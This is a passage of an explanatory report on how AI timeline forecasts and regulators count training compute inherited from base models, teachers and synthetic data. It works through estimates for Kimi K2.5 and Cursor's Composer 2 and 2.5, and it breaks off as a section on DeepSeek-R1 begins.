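# Counting compute inherited from earlier models in AI timeline forecasts

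## What compute-based forecasts compare, and where reused models enter

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Some researchers use it to forecast when developers will build transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They estimate how much training compute such a system would need and how much developers will have each year, then find the first year in which developers will have enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues for starting from compute because it plausibly limits progress more than any other input and because people can measure it, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

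Compute is harder to measure when developers build a new model from an old one. Some of the computation behind the new model was done earlier, sometimes at another company, and a forecaster can include it or leave it out.

### How researchers measure training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that neural networks use. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the usual estimate. To make a prediction the model runs a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the prediction it runs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes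 about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The figure of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which left out some smaller terms, and researchers still use it. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts its training compute at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Qwen3-8B took with a fiftieth as many parameters.

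When a developer does not publish parameter and token counts, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reach in practice, for which it suggests 0.3 for large language models. Both methods measure a single training run, so if the run started from an already trained model, neither counts the compute used to train that model.

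### The stages of training, and two ways to reuse a model

Most of the tokens in these examples belong to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers save the model's parameters, or weights, at the end of pretraining and often during it. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and a trained model that someone trains further is called a base model. In continued pretraining, developers train a base model on more text or code with the same prediction objective. Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

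The same arithmetic applies to every stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts six operations per parameter per token for fine-tuning, as for pretraining. It counts ten for reinforcement learning: two for the forward pass in which the model generates its attempts, two for the forward pass in which a reference model computes how probable those attempts were, and six for training the model on them.

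Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026, was built on another company's model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its researchers started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. They continued its pretraining on a mixture of mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. After users noticed the connection to Kimi, a Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

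In distillation, a new model, the student, trains on the outputs of an older and usually larger model, the teacher, without inheriting its weights. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the compute for one common form, in which the teacher scores every training text, as 6 × student parameters × tokens to train the student, plus 2 × teacher parameters × tokens to run the teacher over the same text. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute. The formula excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that people who count training compute typically leave it out.

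### The comparison that the forecasts share

Better methods and data let developers reach a given performance with less compute. An efficiency multiplier measures this reduction, so a method that halves the compute needed has a multiplier of 2. Effective compute is physical training compute times the multipliers gained since some reference year. A developer who uses 10 units of physical compute with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year has 40 units of effective compute.

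A compute-based forecast then has two sides. The requirement, R, is the compute that transformative AI would take with the reference year's methods. The supply in year t is

E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

where C(t) is physical compute and S(t) is the efficiency multiplier. The predicted date is the year in which E(t) reaches R. Epoch AI published a model in 2023 that has almost exactly this form. It multiplies the money that a developer might put into a training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys, multiplies the result by algorithmic progress, and treats transformative AI as achievable once the product exceeds the requirement. Since nobody knows the inputs well, the model draws them at random many times and reports the share of draws that succeed by each year.

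The threshold can also be gradual. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a gradual threshold in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model compares the same product, C(t) × S(t), with the effective compute at which AI could automate half of the tasks in AI research. The automated share rises smoothly with effective compute on either side of that level.

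As an example of the simple version, suppose the requirement is 1,000 units and the largest training run in year 0 uses 1 unit. Physical compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI has measured since 2010, and the efficiency multiplier grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Physical compute | Efficiency multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
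| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.25 | 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 15.6 | 1,000 |

The forecast is year 3. Nobody will have 1,000 physical units by then, but 64 will be enough because methods will have improved almost sixteenfold. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is plausible. METR assumes that, in the near term, physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows fivefold. Together these give thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute.

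### One model, three counts

Now suppose the developer of the year-0 model started from a base model whose training had used 3 units of compute, and added 1 unit of its own. How much training compute does the new model have?

In the toy case, own-run compute is 1 unit, counting only what the developer used in the latest training effort. Lineage compute is 4 units, because it adds the compute of every earlier model whose weights the developer carried into the new one. The choice matters much less for Composer 2, where the base supplied only a quarter of lineage compute and own-run compute is about three quarters.

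Both counts measure how much compute was used, but a forecaster may care more about what that compute achieved. For this purpose, Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) defines "adjusted compute" as the compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the performance that the actual model reached with reuse. This report calls it the from-scratch equivalent. It holds methods fixed, so it measures the help from the old model and not from new algorithms.

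The from-scratch equivalent depends on how much of the base's training still helps the new model, so a forecaster can't get it from spending records alone. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is called reuse efficiency, or α. On the simplest assumption, the toy model's from-scratch equivalent is 1 + 3α units, which is 4 if the earlier training counts in full and 2.5 if half of it does. If the new training would have worked just as well without the base, the equivalent is 1, and the forecaster can't infer either kind of spending count from the other.

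An experiment at Cursor gives some reason to think that α is above zero. The researchers gave a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Every version used the same reinforcement learning compute, so that compute alone cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not give a value for α, though, because the researchers did not train a comparison model from scratch.

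The from-scratch equivalent also depends on which test is used to define "the same performance". In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this point about effective compute. Composer 2 specializes in code, so matching it from scratch might take a great deal of compute on coding tasks and rather less on general knowledge, which Cursor was not trying to improve.

Distillation makes the counts differ in another way. If a 3-unit teacher replaces the 3-unit base, and training the student takes 1 unit, including the compute used to run the teacher, then lineage compute is 1 unit, the same as own-run compute, because it follows weights and none pass from teacher to student. Yet the student may well perform like a model that took more than 1 unit to train from scratch, and lineage compute leaves out this inheritance.

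### The choice arises on both sides

The supply projection starts from the compute of an existing model, so a forecaster has to decide how to count that compute. The requirement often depends on the same count. For example, the forecaster may have arrived at a requirement of 1,000 units by judging that transformative AI needs a thousand times the compute of the year-0 model. If that model is counted as 4 units instead of 1, the requirement becomes 4,000. The supply also starts from 4 and reaches 4,000 in year 3, as before. But if the forecaster uses 4 for one and 1 for the other, the date moves by 0.6 of a year, or about seven months. It moves earlier if the 4 is used for the supply and later if it is used for the requirement.

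Forecasters can easily produce such a mixture by accident. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the supply is the compute that a developer could buy for a run, which is own-run compute. Epoch AI extrapolated the requirement mostly from scaling laws, but also adjusted it because runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest up to then, had not produced transformative AI. The compute of existing models therefore affects the requirement too, and the forecaster has to decide how to count it. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes the compute of pretrained base models in a model's total and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A forecaster who takes the total for a model with a reused base and compares it with a supply in own-run compute has mixed the counts.

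Even when both sides use the same count, the error cancels only if later models inherit compute in the same proportion as the year-0 model, which has 3 old units for every new one. That proportion varies. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, but *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announced a much larger model that Cursor was training from scratch. That model's lineage compute equals its own-run compute. Developers also change how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

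Two families of forecast have to account for inherited compute. Biological anchors, the method that the researcher Ajeya Cotra set out in a 2020 report, derives the compute requirement from estimates of the computation behind the human brain. Effective-compute models, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), derive it from trends in what existing AI systems can do. For both, the question is which count to use for the requirement and which for the supply, and whether the wrong choice shifts the predicted date enough to matter.

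## Deciding which compute to count

A forecaster can count the compute behind a model in at least four ways, each suited to a different question. These are own-run compute, lineage compute, the from-scratch equivalent, and total research compute, which also includes the developer's experiments and abandoned runs leading up to the model.

### The question behind each count

Own-run compute is the compute a developer needs for the next step when it already has the base model. Cursor could download Kimi K2.5 when it planned Composer 2, so it had to budget only for its own training. Forecasts of spending also produce estimates of own-run compute.

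Lineage compute is useful for questions about the past, such as how much hardware time went into producing a model's weights. It is a weaker guide to performance, because it includes all of a base model's training compute even when that training no longer helps.

The from-scratch equivalent is the compute a newcomer would need to match the model without the base. It is also the quantity that a scaling law relates to performance, because researchers usually fit these laws to models trained from random starting weights. Suppose a forecaster plots the toy model, which added 1 unit of training to a 3-unit base, at its own-run compute of 1 unit. If the base helped, the model will perform better than the curve predicts, and the forecaster may credit new methods for gains that came from the base. If half of the base's training no longer helps, plotting the model at 4 units causes the opposite error,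 because the model will perform worse than the curve predicts.

Total research compute is the compute a company used to work out how to build a model, plus the compute used to train it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Total spending was therefore roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The ratio is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them.

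### What a timeline forecast needs

The requirement in a timeline forecast usually comes from a trend that links compute to performance, so both requirement and supply should be in from-scratch equivalents. If N is the developer's own-run compute and B is the compute behind the base, the toy model's 1 + 3α becomes

from-scratch equivalent = N + αB

Setting the reuse efficiency α to 0 gives own-run compute, and setting it to 1 gives lineage compute. A forecaster who cannot estimate α can run the forecast with each value and treat the two dates as limits. These limits hold only if the new model inherited nothing except weights, because training with a teacher model can raise the from-scratch equivalent above lineage compute.

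Own-run compute is still a necessary input to this formula. It is also the right number for checking whether a developer has enough chips and electricity for a run, because the base model's training is finished and no longer uses any.

Total research compute does not belong in C(t), the physical compute in the supply formula. Experiments help mainly by leading researchers to better methods, which the efficiency multiplier S(t) already measures, so adding experiment compute to C(t) would count the same benefit twice. Forecasts that model S(t) as the product of research can include experiment compute there. This separation is imperfect because some compute outside final runs generates synthetic data (training material produced by a model), which is used directly to train the final model.

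The same amount of compute can improve a model more in one kind of training than in another. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1-high also generates more reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The newcomer in the definition must therefore use the same mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning as the model it is matching. Extrapolating a trend for pretraining alone might give an enormous compute figure for matching o1-high, mostly because the training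 method changed.

### Inherited weights under existing rules

Database keepers and regulators have already had to choose conventions, though for purposes other than forecasting.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts training in a separate fine-tuning column if the developers describe it as fine-tuning or clearly took a pretrained model into a distinct phase of training. Continued pretraining on another company's base model could go in either that column or the main one, so its placement may depend on how the developers describe it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by adding the fine-tuning column to the main one, which includes the base model's compute, after checking that neither already includes the other. The sum is close to lineage compute.

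The choice matters less when it changes the count by less than the measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range extends a factor of three in either direction, even for entries it marks "Confident". Including the base raises Composer 2's count by about a third, which is well within that range, but raises the toy model's count fourfold, which is outside it.

Regulators count compute because some laws apply only to large models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models, and its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks to society. Under non-binding guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules, the total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from or merges into a model, as lineage compute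 does.

The Commission uses a different count to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if its modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The toy developer, which used 1 unit on a 3-unit base, is exactly at the limit. Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base had taken, which is about nine times the limit.

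When a developer combines several old models, adding up all their training compute may overstate how much they contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the large AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers count all of it if they then train the combined model further. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. If a developer combined ten models that took 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would count 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶, because they think the combination mostly pools abilities that its parts already had. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Forecasters don't have to worry about evasion, and the reasoning is attractive for them because it depends on what the old training contributes. When merged models share a base, Erben,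 Negele and colleagues count the base once and add only the separate training, which is also a useful approach for lineage compute.

### Teachers, synthetic data and abandoned runs

The rules differ most on compute that shaped a model without passing on weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including the training of a teacher model. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues also leave it out but count the compute for running the teacher when its outputs are specific to the student. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has no rule for teachers. Excluding the teacher's training can leave out a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

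The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the draft that preceded the guidelines, had no exemption for public data and no explicit exemption for teacher models. It would have let developers estimate the compute behind data obtained from others.

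Erben and colleagues count generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, some 500 times as much as training on that move. They count the search because the resulting positions would be much less useful for training a different model. They would leave out text that a developer could reuse to train other models, although they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Reusability matters for assigning compute to one model among several, but it has little to do with how much the data improved this one, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its estimates, and it reports that generating such data took about a quarter of the pretraining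 compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model.

The same bodies split differently over abandoned runs. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches, and so do Erben and colleagues, who regard them as a contribution to the field's general knowledge. The Commission excludes research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. Casper and colleagues include abandoned runs because developers often train several models with different setups and keep the best. As with the 100 samples, the rejected runs helped by giving the developer something to choose from. A forecaster can leave ordinary experiments to the efficiency multiplier, but has some reason to count the four rejected models if a developer trained five full-size models to obtain one.

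A regulator could also count the compute from a model's whole history, including the base, every model that generated training data, and whatever went into those models in turn, back to random starting weights or to data from before some fixed date. This rule is hard to evade, but it ignores how much each ancestor still contributes, so a distant ancestor that supplied a few documents would get the same weight as the base.

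### Why forecasters cannot simply borrow a legal rule

Legislators use compute to find models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that thresholds should pick out potentially risky models, which regulators can then evaluate properly. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A rule for that purpose can omit a good deal of compute if it omits about the same share from every model, because the models' ranking stays the same and the regulator can adjust the threshold. In a forecast, however, omitting compute from only one side of the comparison moves the predicted date.

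Several legal exemptions also exist for reasons unrelated to performance. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, but a model still learns from it. Casper and colleagues exempt training that serves only to reduce risks to society, to avoid discouraging it. The Frontier Model Forum would have developers report only the best of several variants of a base model, to limit paperwork. A forecaster would need a separate argument for adopting any of these exemptions.

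Forecasters can easily adopt other legal rules. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out recomputation, in which a developer repeats calculations to save memory, because it adds operations without making the model better. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, an error of that size on one side moves the forecast date by less than two months.

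Rules that ignore small amounts of later training need more care. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose that US rules count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. At roughly that point, they find a significant gain in general performance, of about 2%. In the o1-high comparison, however, a share of less than 10% came with a gain of 29 percentage points. Leaving out such a small share hardly changes the total, but the forecaster still has to explain the jump in performance and should attribute it to the new method.

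Lawmakers have occasionally tried to base rules on something like a from-scratch equivalent. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 that would have covered any model developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, used compute and cost instead. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. This ceiling is very loose, because it would put the toy model at up to 10 units although only 4 went into its weights. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were run for other purposes.

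### The argument over open base models

Casper and colleagues exclude the compute used to make anything openly available that a developer gets from others for free, so the Kimi base behind Composer 2 adds nothing to its total. They argue that records of how open models and datasets were made are often too poor to support an estimate, and that an open model does not distinguish one developer from another because anyone can start from it without effort. A developer could evade this rule by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest that regulators may want to count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

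One can make a similar argument for forecasting. If everyone can download the base model, progress is limited by the compute that developers must add to it, which own-run compute measures.

The main objection is that the licence on a set of weights doesn't affect how useful they are. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, a company that paid for the Kimi weights would count them and a company that downloaded them would not, yet both could end up with the same model. A forecaster who counts only the compute the second company used in its own training run will overestimate what that amount of training can do. Casper and colleagues note that modest further training can substantially change a highly capable model, but they leave that case to regulators. Senate Bill 1047 would have addressed it by covering new models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above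 10 million dollars.

A developer reaches the requirement R when the from-scratch equivalent, N + αB, is at least R, or when N ≥ R − αB. A forecaster can therefore exclude the open base from the supply, provided they also subtract its contribution from the requirement. If R is 1,000 units, the best open base took 400 and α is 0.5, developers need to add 800 units of their own. A forecaster who excludes the base but leaves the requirement at 1,000 will predict too late a date. The amount to subtract changes as better open bases appear, so the forecaster still has to project the compute behind them. Keeping the base in the supply, at whatever value of α the evidence supports, is simpler and requires no judgement about licences.

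### One invented model under four conventions

Suppose a company downloads an open base model that another developer trained with 60 units of compute. The company continues the pretraining with 20 units, then uses 10 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It uses 8 more to generate private training text with its own teacher model, which it had earlier trained with 50 units. It also abandons two trial runs that used 12 units in total. Nobody used model-generated data to train the base model or the teacher.

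| Compute | Units | Epoch AI, both columns | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open base model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Continued pretraining | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training the teacher | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Running the teacher | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Abandoned runs | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
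| **Total** | **160** | **90** | **98** | **100** | **148** |

The Commission's total and Casper and colleagues' total differ by only 2 units, but this is a coincidence, because they have just 38 units in common. The Commission adds the base to those 38, while Casper and colleagues add the teacher's training and the abandoned runs. If the company had trained the base itself, Casper and colleagues' total would rise to 160 and the other three would not change. If the teacher, like the base, had been a free download, Casper and colleagues' total would fall to 50.

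The 38 common units are the company's own-run compute, and the Commission's 98 equals lineage compute. With a reuse efficiency of 0.5, the from-scratch equivalent is 38 + 0.5 × 60, or 68 units, which none of the four conventions produces. This figure assumes that the newcomer may use the same teacher. A newcomer without one would need more compute, and forecasters cannot tell how much more from the spending records. The forecaster has to count the teacher either as inherited compute or as part of the improvement in methods, because counting it as both would credit it twice.

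Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators require itemised reports, and itemising is useful for forecasters too. A forecaster who keeps the six rows of the table separate, rather than storing only the total of 98, can recompute any of the counts without starting again when a better estimate of α appears.

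## Adding up the compute behind a real model

Records as complete as the invented company's are rare. For a real model, a forecaster may have a technical report on one stage of training, a percentage from an executive's post on another, and nothing on a third. Combining this evidence takes five steps.

1. Identify the base, then that model's own base, and go on until the chain reaches a model that started from random weights.
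2. Estimate the compute of each stage separately, from parameters and tokens if the developer publishes them, and otherwise from chips or costs.
3. Add up the latest stages for own-run compute and the whole chain for lineage compute.
4. Carry the uncertainty in each stage through to the total.
5. When adding up several models that share a base, count the base once.

Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are good models to practise on. Both are built on Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot AI has published enough to estimate the compute used in that model's largest training stages. Cursor has also said roughly how the compute for its own training compares with the compute for the base.

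### Kimi K2.5 and the model before it

Cursor's researchers chose Kimi K2.5 after testing several base models on coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code, among other things. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion active parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter, training it on one token takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

The compute behind Kimi K2.5 includes two large training stages. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that the developers then took a checkpoint from near the end of that pretraining and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video. This second stage took almost as much compute as the first.

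| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pretraining | 15.5 | 2.98 |
| Vision encoder training | 1 | at most 0.02 |
| Joint pretraining on text, images and video | 15 | 2.88 |
| Training on long documents and videos | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| **Total** | | **6.0** |

The vision encoder turns images into a form the language model can use. Its training involved a trillion tokens but little compute, because Moonshot paired the encoder with a much smaller language model that has 3 billion active parameters. The encoder was built on an image model called SigLIP, which strictly belongs in the chain but is too small to matter.

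The total may be too high because the checkpoint came from near the end of Kimi K2's pretraining, before the model had been trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* gives Kimi K2's total as 15 trillion tokens, and using that figure would lower the estimate by about 2%.

The formula also leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Its cost per token grows with the length of text the model reads at once. In the joint stage that length was about 4,000 tokens, so the omission is small. In the last stage it was about 33,000 and later 262,000 tokens, so that stage's true compute may be several times what the table shows. Even if it were five times as much, the total would rise only to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

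The third gap is post-training. Moonshot openly released the post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, so Cursor probably started from weights that had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table includes neither, so 6.0 × 10²⁴ is a low estimate. Moonshot also used Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and some in-house models to write answers for the fine-tuning data. Lineage compute excludes any training these teachers had outside the chain.

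### Composer 2

Cursor described its own contribution as a share, so the forecaster has to calculate the total from the base model's compute. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, eWeek reported. If 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a quarter, lineage compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and own-run compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures would be half as large if the forecaster had counted only Kimi K2's compute in the base.

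"About a quarter" is loose. If it could mean anything from 20% to 30%, lineage compute lies between 2.0 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and own-run compute between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10²⁵. The ratio between them is much better known, because it depends only on the share:

lineage compute ÷ own-run compute = 1 ÷ (1 − base's share)

For Composer 2 this is 1.33, and it stays between 1.25 and 1.43 across the same range. An error in the base estimate doesn't affect it.

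Reports of the remark also differ. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Robinson attributed a quarter of the *pretraining* to the base. If so, Cursor's reinforcement learning would be additional, and lineage compute would be higher than 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. eWeek reported that he attributed a quarter of all the compute to the base, which is more likely because Cursor later made the same kind of comparison for Composer 2.5.

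Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, described Composer 2's reinforcement learning as "a 4x scale-up", which seems to confirm Robinson's figure but may not. Sanger may have meant four times the reinforcement learning compute of an earlier Composer model. He could also have meant that the whole chain took four times the compute of the base, which would match Robinson's figure of a quarter.

To check whether 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is plausible for a model of this size, we can convert it to tokens. If Cursor had used it all for continued pretraining, at six operations per active parameter per token, it would have been enough for about 94 trillion tokens. For reinforcement learning, at ten operations, it would have been enough for about 56 trillion. Both are several times the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Kimi K2, which is a lot for a company adapting someone else's model.

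Attention is probably part of the explanation again. Cursor used most of its continued pretraining compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and its reinforcement learning tasks involved long coding sessions, so each token took more compute than the formula allows. It is also possible that Robinson was comparing chip time rather than operations. Reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle, so Cursor's share would be larger in chip time than in FLOP.

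It is also unclear which work the remark covers. Cursor paid another company, Fireworks AI, to run the model as it generated attempts at coding tasks. On the ten-operation count, generating those attempts took a fifth of the reinforcement learning compute, and a total covering only Cursor's own training chips would omit that fifth.

The fourfold increase in lineage compute from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 looks like a large gain on one test and a small one on another. On CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 73.7, and Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor measured only 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 when it ran the public test in its own software, so part of the difference between the two gains comes from how each company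 ran the tests.

### Composer 2.5 and the 85% figure

Cursor writes on its *Composer* page that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute "goes into additional training and RL" (reinforcement learning). From this sentence alone, it is unclear whether the 85% is a share of all the compute in the model's history or only of the compute that Cursor used.

The chart beside it has three bars, for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, and Composer's training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot trained the first two, so the 85% must be a share of the whole chain, and the base accounts for the other 15%. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* puts the two Moonshot bars at 7.5% each. That matches the table above, where Kimi K2's pretraining and the later Kimi K2.5 stages each come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The match suggests that Cursor estimated the base from Moonshot's published token counts, much as the table does.

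If 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 15%, the totals follow.

| Compute in 10²⁴ FLOP | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base's share of lineage compute | about 25% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5, including Kimi K2 | 6 | 6 |
| Own-run compute | 18 | 34 |
| Lineage compute | 24 | 40 |
| Lineage ÷ own-run | 1.33 | 1.18 |

Both columns depend on the same base estimate, so they share any error in it. If the base estimate is 10% too low, every FLOP figure in the table is 10% too low, but Cursor's own training is still about 1.9 times as large for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. The uncertainty in "about a quarter" does affect that ratio, which could be between 1.4 and 2.4. A forecaster who treated the two models' errors as independent would overstate how much the base estimate adds to the uncertainty in the ratio, and might miss the uncertainty from "about a quarter".

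It is unclear whether the 85% covers some of Composer 2.5's stages. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, and the figure may not include the compute used to generate and check them. Cursor also corrected the model's mistakes by distillation from a teacher, which was the same model with a short hint added to its input. There is therefore no separate teacher to account for, only the extra forward passes.

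The own-run figure also depends on where Composer 2.5 started. It shares an open checkpoint with Composer 2, so the developers probably started again from that checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, rather than from Composer 2. The training details fit this, as the developers used Muon as the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) for Composer 2.5's continued pretraining but AdamW for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, similarly describes Cursor as following Composer 2's recipe.

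But Cursor could have started from Composer 2's weights and counted the earlier work in the 85%. Lineage compute would then still be 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 1.6 × 10²⁵ of it would be new, and the ratio of lineage to own-run compute would be 2.5 instead of 1.18.

### Counting the shared base once

Each model's lineage compute includes all of its base model's compute, because each model needed all of it. But adding lineage totals together, for example to estimate how much compute the world has used on training, can count a shared base more than once. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, Composer 2's 24 and Composer 2.5's 40 add up to 64, but this counts Kimi K2.5's 6 twice. The correct total is 6 + 18 + 34 = 58.

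The error grows with the number of models in the chain. If the forecaster's list also has entries for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, at 3 and 6 units, the four lineage totals add up to 73. The correct total is still 58, because it already includes the compute for both Moonshot models. The forecaster can avoid the mistake by storing each stage of training as its own entry, with a link to the stage before it, and adding up stages instead of models.

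Reuse also affects growth rates. Cursor said that its larger from-scratch model, a joint project with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, would use ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's lineage compute, the new model will take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lineage compute would then grow tenfold, but own-run compute would grow nearly twelvefold, from 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the new model has no base and all its compute counts as its own. Someone who fitted a trend to Cursor's own-run compute would mistake part of the switch away from a borrowed base for growth in total compute.

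In June 2026 Cursor presented a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters and said it had pretrained the model on over 100,000 chips, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型*. A month later SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.5 may be the model Cursor described as trained from scratch, but a forecaster would need to confirm this before recording it as having no base model.

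### DeepSeek-R1, where the base is nearly everything

Composer's developers used several times as much compute as their base model had taken. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly the opposite case. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, in January 2025.

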